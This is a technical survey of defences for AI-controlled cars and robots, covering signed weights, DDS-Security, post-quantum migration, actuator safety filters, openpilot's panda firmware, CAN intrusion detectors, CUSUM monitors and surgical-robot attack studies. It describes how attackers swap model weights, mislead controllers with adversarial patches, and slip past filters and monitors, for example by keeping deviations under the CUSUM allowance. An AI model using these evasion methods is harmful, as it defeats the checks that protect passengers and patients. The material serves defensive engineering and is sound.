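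Breier and Hou examined ten published hardware attacks on car components. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. A manufacturer with a limited budget should therefore probably secure these mechanisms before it lengthens its authentication tags.

Secure boot checks software only when the unit starts, so an intruder who exploits a flaw later can control the unit until it restarts, and can often break in again afterwards. Some techniques check software while it runs, but Serag and colleagues note that these often need extra computation and special hardware, and that researchers haven't evaluated many of them for CAN.

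Secure boot has to check more than program code when the controller is an AI, because the controller's behaviour also depends on the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its standing instructions and its calibration data. If the signature covers only the code, someone could swap the weights for a version trained to misbehave, and the computer would start normally. Checking many gigabytes of weights at every start takes time, so designers may prefer to check them at installation and keep them in storage that the running software can't change. If the model runs on a remote server, secure boot in the car can't check it.

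### DDS-Security and SROS2 for robots

AUTOSAR warns that it developed SecOC only for cars and has not tested it for other uses. Many robots run ROS 2, an open-source framework in which separate programs handle tasks such as vision, planning and motor control. These programs usually exchange messages through middleware that follows the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. *DDS-Security* adds authentication, encryption and access control to this middleware. The *SROS2* tools create the keys and permission files a ROS 2 robot needs to use DDS-Security.

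Each program receives a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the kinds of message it may send or receive. When two programs first connect, they check each other's certificates and agree on secret keys, which they use to tag or encrypt their messages. A camera program with a valid certificate still can't send motor commands unless its list allows them.

Robot programs usually communicate over Ethernet or inside one computer, where full 128-bit tags fit easily, but authentication still adds overhead. Every pair of programs that authenticates separately needs its own exchange at startup, so *n* programs need up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 exchanges, or 190 for 20 programs. The tag and its accompanying data can more than double the size of a short speed command. They add almost nothing to the size of a camera image, but encrypting a stream of images uses processor time that the AI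 model may also need. If privacy allows, a team can save some of that time by tagging images without encrypting them. The total delay depends heavily on the processor and the messages, so the team has to measure it on its own robot.

Maintaining the system may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. Developers have to update the permissions whenever they add a program, and an expired certificate can stop a working robot. The protection is also off by default, and some manufacturers have shipped robots without it. SROS2 normally stores private keys as ordinary files, so an intruder who takes over the computer may be able to copy them.

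DDS-Security also doesn't protect commands after they leave the middleware. If a motor is connected by a CAN bus or a serial cable, the program that drives it checks the DDS tag and then sends the motor an unprotected message. The robot needs separate protection for that last link.

### The December 2026 cryptography warnings

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum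 computer. He said the discovery was separate from research Anthropic had published that week on a theoretical quantum attack against the next generation of standards.

Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Without knowing which algorithms are in question, carmakers can't tell whether their vehicles are affected, but they can work out which failures would matter most.

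The most serious cryptographic break would be in the signatures that protect software updates. Most signatures used today depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Someone who could forge a manufacturer's signature could install malicious software in every car that accepts it, and that software could then use the cars' own keys to authenticate its commands.

**Symmetric tags.** SecOC's tags use a shared secret key and AES. Known quantum attacks weaken AES much less than they weaken current digital signatures, and a longer key restores most of the margin. Guessing the 24- or 28-bit tag would still be the easiest way to forge a SecOC message, and that doesn't require a quantum computer. Officials are urging a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, which mainly replaces signatures and methods of agreeing on keys. This suggests that the discovery concerns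 those, but the agencies haven't confirmed it. If it affects AES instead, the repair would be much harder, because many chips have AES built into their circuits.

*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. A recording of an old steering command is worthless, but a recording of a server sending a car its secret keys could be valuable years later if the car still uses them. Manufacturers should therefore replace the keys after upgrading the connection that delivers them.

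Long service lives make this harder. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A car sold in 2026 could easily still be on the road in 2040, and nobody can change its first boot program. If that program can check only one type of signature, a software update can't add another.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes agility, the ability to change algorithms, as the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in any single algorithm. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats this ability as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. A vehicle or robot therefore needs spare memory for larger keys and signatures, a boot program that supports a second algorithm, and a tested way to replace keys. It must also be able to permanently stop accepting the old algorithm, or an attacker can keep using it. During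 the changeover, a manufacturer can sign each update with both the old and new algorithms and have the machine require both signatures.

The smallest version of ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. That size is negligible in an update of several gigabytes, but one signature would fill 303 messages on a classic CAN bus. Steering commands will therefore probably keep their symmetric tags, while updates move to post-quantum signatures.

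The NSA's advice is for operators of national security systems, and Britain's end-of-2030 deadline is for the highest-priority systems. Neither is a rule for ordinary cars. But a car designed now may not go on sale until close to that date, so it makes little sense to give it a boot program that can't change algorithms.

### Harmful commands with valid tags

Authentication proves that someone with access to the right key sent a command, but not that the command is wise or the sender uncompromised. An attacker who takes over the computer hosting the AI model can have its protected hardware tag any steering request, which then reaches the steering unit with a valid tag and a current counter. A dangerous request from a model tricked by a road sign also arrives with both, because the software and weights are still genuine. Serag and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a compromised brake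 unit sends false readings under its own identity. Only a comparison with the rest of the car's behaviour can expose these readings, and modelling a whole car well enough to do this reliably is still difficult.

Software between the model and the motor may also have to translate commands. The *DrivingBench* software, for example, turned a steering percentage into a request for turning force. A tag on the original request doesn't cover the translated one, so the computer that translates it has to check one tag and create another. Anyone who controls that computer can substitute a different command between those two steps. Designers can reduce this risk by translating commands on as few computers as possible and giving each the same protection as the controller. A valid tag also doesn't show that a turn is safe, so the steering unit has to check the command's content and refuse, for example,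 a turn that is too sharp for the car's speed.

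## Enforcing limits at the actuator

A safety filter checks what each command would do, whoever sent it, and trims or refuses any command that falls outside the filter's limits. Engineers put this small component as close to the actuator as they can and verify it separately from the controller.

Segmentation and authentication help keep the received command, *u′*, equal to the issued one, *u*. When *u* is dangerous, a safety filter replaces it with a different command. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), such a filter should keep the machine safe and keep *u′* as close to *u* as safety allows.

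The filter doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it gets no harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again each time the controller changes. This suits AI models, which developers replace often and can't verify completely. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter adds to confidence in a controller but doesn't replace that confidence. Feng and colleagues say filters are needed because guardrails that check text can't establish whether an action respects the limits of the hardware or the surroundings.

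### Range and rate limits

The simplest filter is a range limit. If the largest allowed steering angle is *L* in either direction, the filter calculates

*u′* = max(−*L*, min(*L*, *u*))

With *L* set to 20 degrees, a request for 18 degrees passes unchanged, and a request for 90 becomes 20. A rate limit restricts how far each command can move from the previous one, which prevents sudden movements. Neither limit needs a sensor. Both use only a few comparisons, so engineers can test them thoroughly.

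A fixed limit has to suit every situation, though, and a steering limit low enough for the motorway would make the car almost impossible to park. At 3.5 metres per second, the top speed in *DrivingBench*, turning the steering wheel 18 degrees would accelerate the car sideways at only about 0.1 m/s². At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the same angle would produce about 7.5 m/s², close to the most that tyres can hold on a dry road. These figures come from a simple geometric model with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steering ratio of 14 to 1.

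### Limits that depend on speed

A better filter caps the car's sideways acceleration instead of the steering angle. This acceleration is *v*²/*R* for a car travelling at speed *v* around a bend of radius *R*. With a cap of 3 m/s², the filter allows no turn tighter than a radius of *v*²/3, which is 33 metres at 10 metres per second and 300 metres at 30. In the same simple model, the filter would cut the 18-degree request to about 7 degrees on the motorway and allow it in full in the car park. The 2015 Jeep's 5-mile-per-hour restriction was a cruder limit of this kind.

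Like the gateway's check that a car is parked, this filter needs a speed reading that an attacker can't falsify. If two readings differ, the filter should use the higher one.

Even with a correct speed reading, a false command within the cap could take a car out of its lane in less than a second. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, has (3.5 − 1.8)/2 = 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At a constant lateral acceleration *a*, it covers a distance *s* in time *t* = √(2*s*/*a*), so at the full 3 m/s² it could reach the line in √(1.7/3), or about 0.75 seconds.

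In practice the acceleration takes time to build. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* lists a bound of 0.5 g per second, about 5 m/s³, which it attributes to UN Regulation 79. If the filter enforced that bound too, the acceleration would take 0.6 seconds to reach 3 m/s², and the car would cross the line after about 1.0 second.

*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) takes 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time. To keep the car in its lane that long, the cap on lateral acceleration would have to be about 0.27 m/s². At 30 metres per second, the car could then not follow a bend with a radius under 3.3 kilometres. No single cap can allow ordinary driving and still give a driver that much time to react. An AI controller as slow as those in *DrivingBench* would need an even lower cap.

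A filter that also measured the distance to the lane line could allow 3 m/s² in a bend and block it on a straight, but finding the line would require a camera and software to interpret the images.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The *Simplex architecture* uses that kind of information about the surroundings. It pairs the main controller with a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. When a monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to the backup while there is still time to prevent harm. In a car, the backup might only brake and hold the lane.

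Fighter aircraft already use this design. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The monitor would have worked the same way if an AI model had been flying instead of a human.

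The hard part is deciding when to switch. A car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but nothing can save it. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, this means keeping

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

where *d* is the distance left and *b* is the strongest braking available. With 50 metres left and braking of 7 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 26 metres per second (95 kilometres per hour). If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², it falls to 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). A monitor that assumes a dry road will switch too late on a wet one.

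For more complicated machines, engineers often can't write the safe region as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre for each command, and accept the command only if the backup would still work afterwards. Otherwise, the machine follows the last plan that passed this check. Engineers then don't have to fully verify the backup program, because the monitor checks each plan before relying on it.

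Designers also decide when the main controller gets control back. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the danger has passed. If the main controller is compromised, the car might then alternate between hard braking and following the attacker's commands. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a set condition is met, such as a manual reset. Latching is usually the better choice against an attacker, but it lets a single dangerous command take the car out of service.

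False alarms also matter. The F-16 system's requirements put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch is abrupt, because the machine follows either one controller or the other. A *control barrier function* allows a filter to correct a command only as much as safety requires. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x*, such as its position and speed. The function is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter then chooses the *u′* closest to *u* that satisfies

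∇*h*(*x*)ᵀ(*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u′*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

Here *f* describes how the state changes without a command, *B* describes what the command adds, and *α* is a positive number that engineers set. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin *h* changes. The margin can shrink no faster than *α* times its current value, so it can't shrink at all when it reaches zero. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee that a machine starting in the safe region stays there.

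Suppose a warehouse robot takes speed commands, and *h* is its distance from a wall minus the gap it must keep. Driving towards the wall at speed *u′* reduces *h* at the rate *u′*, so the condition becomes *u′* ≤ *αh*. If *α* is 0.5 per second, a request for 3 metres per second passes when *h* is 8 metres, because the limit is 4 metres per second. When *h* is 2 metres, the filter reduces the request to 1 metre per second. A smaller *α* makes the filter step in earlier and more gradually. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses one such parameter to move between a permissive check and early intervention.

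This example assumes that the robot changes speed instantly. A heavy vehicle can't, so its function has to account for stopping distance, as the Simplex condition above does. Finding a suitable function for a complex machine is generally difficult. The filter can also reach a state in which no available command satisfies the condition, for instance because the brakes are too weak. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides ways to check in advance where this can happen, including cases that tuning can't fix. These checks apply to machines with linear dynamics, which excludes a car near the limit of its grip.

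### Choosing a design

| Design | Information it needs | What engineers have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | The present and previous commands | A few comparisons |
| Speed-dependent limits | The same, plus a trustworthy speed | The comparisons, the limit for each speed and the source of the reading |
| Simplex | The state of the machine and its surroundings; a prediction of the backup manoeuvre | The monitor and the switch, and either the backup or the check on its plans |
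| Control barrier function | The same state; a model of how the machine responds to any command | The function, the model, the calculation, and that a permitted command always exists |

The designs further down the table can prevent more kinds of harm, but they depend on more sensors and software, each of which an attacker might reach. A sensible arrangement is to put range and speed limits inside the steering and brake units and run the more complex filters above them, so that the simple limits still apply if a complex filter fails. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar nested arrangement for drones, with separate filters for stability, guidance, route and mission.

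A filter that uses its own AI model to predict what each command will lead to would be about as hard to verify as the controller it checks. A confident but wrong prediction can also make a dangerous action look certified, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*.

### openpilot and panda

openpilot, the basis of the *DrivingBench* car's software, has a public example of a separate filter. A neural network decides where the car should go, while a small computer called panda connects openpilot to the car and runs its own safety firmware. openpilot's developer, comma.ai, sets two main requirements in its documentation page *Safety*. The driver must be able to retake control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react.

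For the first requirement, panda stores whether control messages are allowed. Turning on cruise control allows them, and pressing the brake immediately blocks them, whatever the neural network outputs. For the second, panda limits the commands themselves. Zhou and colleagues report limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for deceleration. comma.ai states that, under its steering limits, maximum steering effort takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre sideways, which is close to the result of the lane calculation above.

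comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that this arrangement makes functional safety independent of the neural network. Users can replace the driving model if they leave panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. But anyone who modifies the safety code has to keep the full set of safety tests passing and can't use the openpilot trademark.

These tests are possible because the filter is small. The documentation of *opendbc*, the code library that contains the safety rules, describes separate tests for each supported car variant, which together must run every line of the safety code. No comparable test could cover every decision of a neural network. Other tools check the code against MISRA C, a set of programming rules for critical software. By default, panda sends nothing to the car until someone selects a safety mode, and released versions leave out some of the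 riskier modes, including one named for allowing all output. However, running every line doesn't test every combination of inputs, and comma.ai based its requirements on an analysis of hazards and failures. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an attacker could replace the firmware.

The design also relies heavily on the driver. comma.ai writes that in this kind of system "doing nothing is always a safe option", because a person can take over the steering. In a driverless car, a filter that blocks every steering command in the middle of a bend would cause a crash.

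### When researchers corrupted openpilot's commands

Zhou and colleagues tested how much harm an attacker could do within such limits. They connected openpilot to a driving simulator and corrupted its acceleration, braking and steering commands after the software issued them. The car approached a slower vehicle in four scenarios, and a simulated driver could intervene. The simulator doesn't run panda's firmware, so the team kept the corrupted commands within panda's limits.

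The 1,440 runs of the main attack produced 1,201 hazards (83.4%), defined as following too closely, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane. Of these runs, 641 ended in a collision. Openpilot gave no alert in 99.7% of the hazardous runs, and its forward collision warning never activated. False steering to the right caused a collision in all 240 runs. False braking caused a hazard in 231 of 240 runs but no collisions, so the hazard rate overstates how often people would have been hurt.

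The simulated driver prevented only one hazard, but it prevented 511 in a comparison set with somewhat stronger commands, which panda might have blocked. The limits seem to have made the attacks harder to notice, though this is partly a result of how the team built the driver. It reacted to openpilot's alerts, to speeding and to commands beyond the limits, but would not have noticed a lane line getting closer. A real driver might have prevented more of the gradual hazards. Steering hazards, however, developed in under 1.7 seconds on average, and the simulated driver needed 2.5 seconds to respond.

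The simulated road also made the car easier to crash. openpilot crossed lane lines even without an attack, and the car started close to the right-hand guardrail, which helps explain why false steering to the left caused only one collision. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often such an attack would succeed on a real road, but they show that commands can pass a range check and still cause a crash. The team concluded that cars need automated checks at the last computing stage before the actuators.

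### What the other interventions prevented

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested several protections together, using a newer version of openpilot and a different simulator. They falsified openpilot's perception rather than its commands, so openpilot itself generated the wrong commands. They also rebuilt panda's range check in software and gave the simulated driver more cues to notice, including a short following distance and a nearby lane line.

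Every run without protection ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination prevented. Each figure is based on roughly 120 runs.

| Protection | False distance to the car ahead | False path curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and range check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency braking, falsified data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
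| Emergency braking, independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, range check and independent emergency braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Adding the range check to the driver changed the results in the first two columns by amounts small enough to be chance. In the third, prevention fell by 31 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues don't explain. They didn't test the range check alone, so the study provides little evidence that it helps against false perception. It is unlikely to help much, because a misled controller can cause a crash with commands that are within range.

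The two emergency braking systems used the same logic, but the one with its own data prevented every accident caused by a false distance, while the one that relied on the falsified data prevented fewer than a fifth. The simulation assumed that the independent data was always correct, so a system with a real sensor would do somewhat worse.

The protections also interfered with each other. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver, range check and emergency braking together. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver even when steering would have helped more. Engineers therefore have to test protections in combination, because one that passes its own tests can still make the others less effective.

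The team also tried a small neural network that took over when its outputs differed too much from openpilot's. When openpilot was given false distances, the network nearly eliminated collisions with the car ahead, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of runs. Overall, the network prevented 32.5% of accidents, fewer than the driver did.

### What a filter can't prevent

Limits restrict how violent a wrong command can be, but not its purpose. A compromised controller can stop a car on a railway crossing or slowly follow someone without exceeding 3 m/s². *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that Simplex-style filters for cars mainly check local safety, such as whether the car will hit something or leave the road. It proposes also checking whether a command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas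 and stay within its remaining budget. This would catch some misuse, but the filter would need a trustworthy copy of the mission, because an attacker who could change the destination could make the wrong trip pass these checks.

An attacker can also use false data to make a filter cause harm. If the attacker makes an obstacle appear on an empty motorway, a working Simplex monitor will brake hard. The F-16 system doesn't start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a wrong reading could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible. An attacker can send plausible readings, so the filter, like the controller, needs a second source of evidence.

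Where the filter runs matters as much as what it checks. If it is a program on the AI driving computer, an intruder who controls that computer can switch it off. A separate computer like panda avoids this, but Zhou and colleagues note that an attacker might still disable its checks or send commands from a point between it and the actuator. Limits inside the steering unit give an attacker the fewest ways to bypass them. That unit needs the same protection against reprogramming as a gateway, because attackers do target such components, as they did a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017. The F-16 system's off switch helped pilots trust it, but a machine that attackers can reach remotely should have only a physical off switch.

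Tight limits can also block a manoeuvre that would save someone. From 30 metres per second, a car restricted to panda's 3.5 m/s² needs about 129 metres to stop, compared with 56 metres at 8 m/s². A driver using openpilot can press the pedal harder, but a driverless car with the same limit could not make an emergency stop. Raising the limit for every command would let an attacker brake just as hard in traffic.

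Designers can instead keep the AI controller's ordinary limit low and let a separate emergency system brake harder when its own sensors detect an obstacle. An attacker would then have to spoof those sensors as well as take over the controller. Emergency swerves are more difficult because the filter has to determine whether the next lane is empty, and an error could be as deadly as hitting the original obstacle. For most driverless cars, it is probably better to allow only hard, straight-line braking in an emergency, even though this will sometimes rule out a swerve that a good driver would have made.

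## Detecting tampering and reaching a safe state

A false command can carry a valid tag and stay within every limit a safety filter enforces. A person or an automated system then has to notice the tampering in time and bring the machine to a *safe state*, in which it is unlikely to cause harm. A monitor can look for tampering in the machine's messages or motion.

### Watching the network for messages that don't belong

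An *intrusion detection system* on a CAN bus learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when the traffic changes. This is feasible because control units send most CAN messages at fixed intervals, such as every 20 milliseconds.

*Fingerprinting Electronic Control Units for Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (Cho and Shin, 2016) describes three attacks on this traffic. In a fabrication attack, a compromised unit adds false messages to the genuine ones. In a suspension attack, a unit stops sending. In a masquerade, the attacker silences one unit and uses another to send false messages at the silenced unit's rate. Counting messages should expose fabrication and suspension, but a masquerade leaves the count unchanged. The 2016 Jeep attack, which silenced a genuine unit before sending false messages in its place, was close to a masquerade.

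Cho and Shin's detector recognises senders by their clocks. Each control unit times its messages with its own quartz crystal, and the crystals run at slightly different speeds, so two clocks can drift apart by as much as 2.4 seconds in a day. The detector estimates each sender's clock speed from the intervals between its messages. A sudden change suggests that a different unit is sending them. On a prototype network and three real vehicles, the false-alarm rate was 0.055%. The detector would miss an attacker who takes over an AI-run car's driving computer and sends false steering requests from it, because the expected clock would still be timing the messages.

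A detector that works well on one car often doesn't work as well on another. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) tested five detectors on seven public datasets and scored them with F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct. One detector scored 99.9% on the Volvo recordings from its original evaluation, but 30% on an Opel Astra and 23% on a Renault Clio. Another scored 30% on the Opel and 89% on the Renault, although the attacks on the two cars were identical.

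The type of attack mattered just as much. Koltai and colleagues tested three of the detectors, and the best score for each type was 94% against floods of messages, 51% against replayed messages and under 14% against suspension, which stops messages from arriving. Missing messages should be easy to notice, but none of the three detectors was a simple timer that detects when a message misses its deadline. Designers should put such a timer in every unit that depends on regular commands, whatever other detector the car has.

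Some high detection scores may come from flaws in the data. In one widely used dataset, researchers recorded the attacks while the car was stationary and the normal traffic while it was moving. A detector could do well on that data by learning to tell whether the car was moving.

### Comparing the motion with the command

A monitor can also check whether the machine moves as it should, rather than checking message patterns. Akowuah and Kong define a *physical invariant* as a property that always holds because a system's motion follows physical laws. For example, a car that brakes on a level road slows down. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the motion a command should produce, then compares the prediction with the sensor readings.

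The difference is the *residual*. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) defines it as

*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*)

where *y*(*k*) is the measurement at step *k* and *ŷ*(*k*) is the prediction. Ideally the residual is zero until an attack begins. In practice it never stays at zero, because sensors are noisy and no model is exact. The model also has to include ordinary lag, such as the slow steering response of the *DrivingBench* Corolla.

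*Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to eleven vehicles, including four-rotor and six-rotor drones and a ground rover. The check detected false sensor readings, altered motor signals and altered control settings, and it needed very little computing time.

The monitor needs its own trustworthy copy of the command that the controller issued, *u*, to compare with the motion. If it instead uses the command that the actuator received, *u′*, a motor that accurately carries out an attacker's command will look healthy.

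### Adding up small deviations

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold. An attacker can avoid it by keeping each deviation small. The cumulative sum test, or *CUSUM*, adds the deviations up. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the rule as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *S*ₖ + *r*ₖ − *δ*)

where *r*ₖ is the size of the residual, ignoring its sign, and *S* starts at zero. The allowance *δ* is a little larger than the normal residual, so the total keeps falling back to zero when nothing is wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *γ*, then starts again from zero.

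Suppose a steering monitor takes ten readings a second, with *δ* set to 0.5 degrees and *γ* to 2 degrees. An attacker alters the steering slightly from the fifth reading onward.

| Reading | Residual (degrees) | Residual − *δ* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
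| 8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.2: alarm |

A single-reading test with a threshold of 1.5 degrees would have missed this attack. CUSUM detects it on the fourth altered reading, within about 0.4 seconds. In the simple steering model used earlier for safety filters, one extra degree at 30 metres per second moves a centred car to the lane line in about two seconds, so there is time to act.

Doubling *γ* to 4 degrees would reduce false alarms but delay this alarm by roughly another 0.4 seconds. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to choose the threshold from the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. CUSUM's advantage over single-reading tests extends beyond vehicles. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) recommends it for power grids because it is more sensitive to small, persistent deviations.

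An attacker can still evade CUSUM. A steady deviation of 0.5 degrees adds nothing to the total, but at motorway speed it would take the car to the lane line in just under three seconds if nothing corrected it. The controller would usually steer back, and the attack might go unnoticed.

### Altered commands on a surgical robot

The RAVEN II is a research robot with two surgical arms that a surgeon operates from a console. Software on a control computer turns the surgeon's movements into motor commands, checks them against fixed limits and sends them through interface boards to the motors. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) assumed that an attacker had already reached the control computer through the hospital's network. Their malware changed the motor commands after the software had checked them. The altered commands kept the proper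 format, and nothing checked them again after that point.

The arms jumped by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, even though the surgeon's intention and the software's original command were both correct. In a few cases the jump broke the robot's cables, and in a patient it could tear tissue.

The team's defence predicts what each command will do before the motors receive it. It models the three joints that do most to position the instrument, calculates their next movement and checks for a jump of more than 1 millimetre within one or two milliseconds, a limit based on advice from surgeons. To reduce false alarms, it reacts only if motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed all exceed thresholds that the team set from 600 runs without attacks.

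They tested this detector against two attacks, mainly in simulation, and repeated representative tests on the robot. One attack altered the surgeon's inputs after the software received them, and the other altered the motor commands after the safety checks.

| Attack | Detector | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs (1,925 runs) | Model-based | 89.8% | 12.4% |
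| | Robot's existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Motor commands (1,361 runs) | Model-based | 99.8% | 11.8% |
| | Robot's existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% |

The detector can block a command in the same cycle, because its prediction takes an average of 0.011 milliseconds and the robot's control loop repeats every millisecond. The existing checks often reacted only after the arm had moved. The normal control loop corrected small errors that lasted 64 milliseconds or less, so they did not affect the arm's position.

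The false alarms are a serious problem. When the detector raises an alarm, it holds the robot in its last safe position or triggers an emergency stop, so a 12% false alarm rate would interrupt about one in eight runs that should have continued. Alemzadeh and colleagues count an unwanted halt during surgery among the harms an attacker might want to cause, and false alarms can cause the same harm without an attack.

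As with a safety filter, the detector's location matters. The team recommends putting it as close to the motors as possible. The small processor on the interface board may be too weak to run the model, so they suggest a separate, trusted hardware module.

### Slower and smaller changes

Ten years later, *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) examined how small a change a monitor could detect on the same type of robot. The researchers altered recordings of normal operation to simulate attacks and had a neural network score 227-millisecond stretches. They counted a change as detectable if an altered stretch scored higher than a normal one at least nine times in ten.

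By that measure, the network could detect a sudden false reading equivalent to 0.14 millimetres at the instrument's tip, well below the 1 millimetre that the team treated as the clinical limit. It could detect a change that built up gradually over the stretch only once the change reached 1.3 millimetres.

A working monitor also needs a threshold, and the results were much worse with one. The monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision would mean about 16 alarms an hour. Under any alarm limit that the team's data could support, no threshold reliably caught the sudden changes, the gradual ones or added noise, because some normal stretches looked too much like attacks.

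The network could not detect very slow changes at any setting. Under a 500-gram load, the robot's cables stretched enough in six hours to make one joint's reported position wrong by 0.8 degrees, but the change within each stretch of data was thousands of times smaller than the normal variation. The team caught this drift with an hourly check that compared the joint's error, measured by an external sensor, with the positions of two other motors that share a cable. An attacker who altered both sets of readings consistently could defeat that check. Attackers have hidden damage at industrial plants by falsifying the plants' readings.

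The study also shows why the monitor needs the original command. A test that compared the requested position with the reported one could detect altered motor forces at 0.53 millimetres, because the arm moved away from its target. When the attacker altered the requested position itself, the change had to reach 2.85 millimetres before the test could detect it, because the arm followed the false target and soon matched it. This kind of attack is harder to detect on a machine that follows commands more accurately.

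Zhang and colleagues argue that detection matters more when no surgeon is watching, because an autonomous controller may act on false feedback. All their recordings came from a robot under human control, so nobody has yet tested these limits on an autonomous one.

### False alarms by the hour

The false-alarm problem is worse for a monitor that judges every message. At 1,000 messages a second, a car's network carries 3.6 million messages an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If one hour of driving in 10,000 included an attack, the operator would receive 3.6 million false alarms for every hour that included one. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false even if the detector is accurate, which statisticians call the *base-rate problem*.

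Published detectors have false alarm rates above 0.01%. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested five machine-learning detectors on 450,554 normal messages and 14,899 attack messages from a real car. The detectors raised between 384 false alarms (0.085%) and 966 (0.21%). At 1,000 messages a second, those rates would produce about 3,070 to 7,720 false alarms an hour. The detector with the fewest false alarms missed about 25% of the attack messages, the most of the five, while the one with the most false alarms missed 11%.

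A car that drives an hour a day would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.3 billion messages to have only one false alarm a year. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would still produce about 274 a day.

No detector is likely to reach that rate by judging messages one at a time, so designers have to combine evidence from several messages. If the monitor waited for three consecutive messages of the same type to look wrong, a 0.01% error rate would produce a false alarm about once in 278,000 hours, assuming independent errors. But errors aren't independent in practice, because a pothole or a failing sensor can make dozens of messages in a row look wrong. An attacker could also avoid triggering the alarm if genuine messages kept arriving between the false ones. A running total like CUSUM handles such gaps better.

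The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what an alarm does. A car can log a suspicious message thousands of times a day without bothering anyone, and it can slow down slightly a few times a year, but it should almost never stop on a motorway by mistake. The monitor should therefore require much stronger evidence for a drastic response than for a mild one.

### What the AI controller can notice

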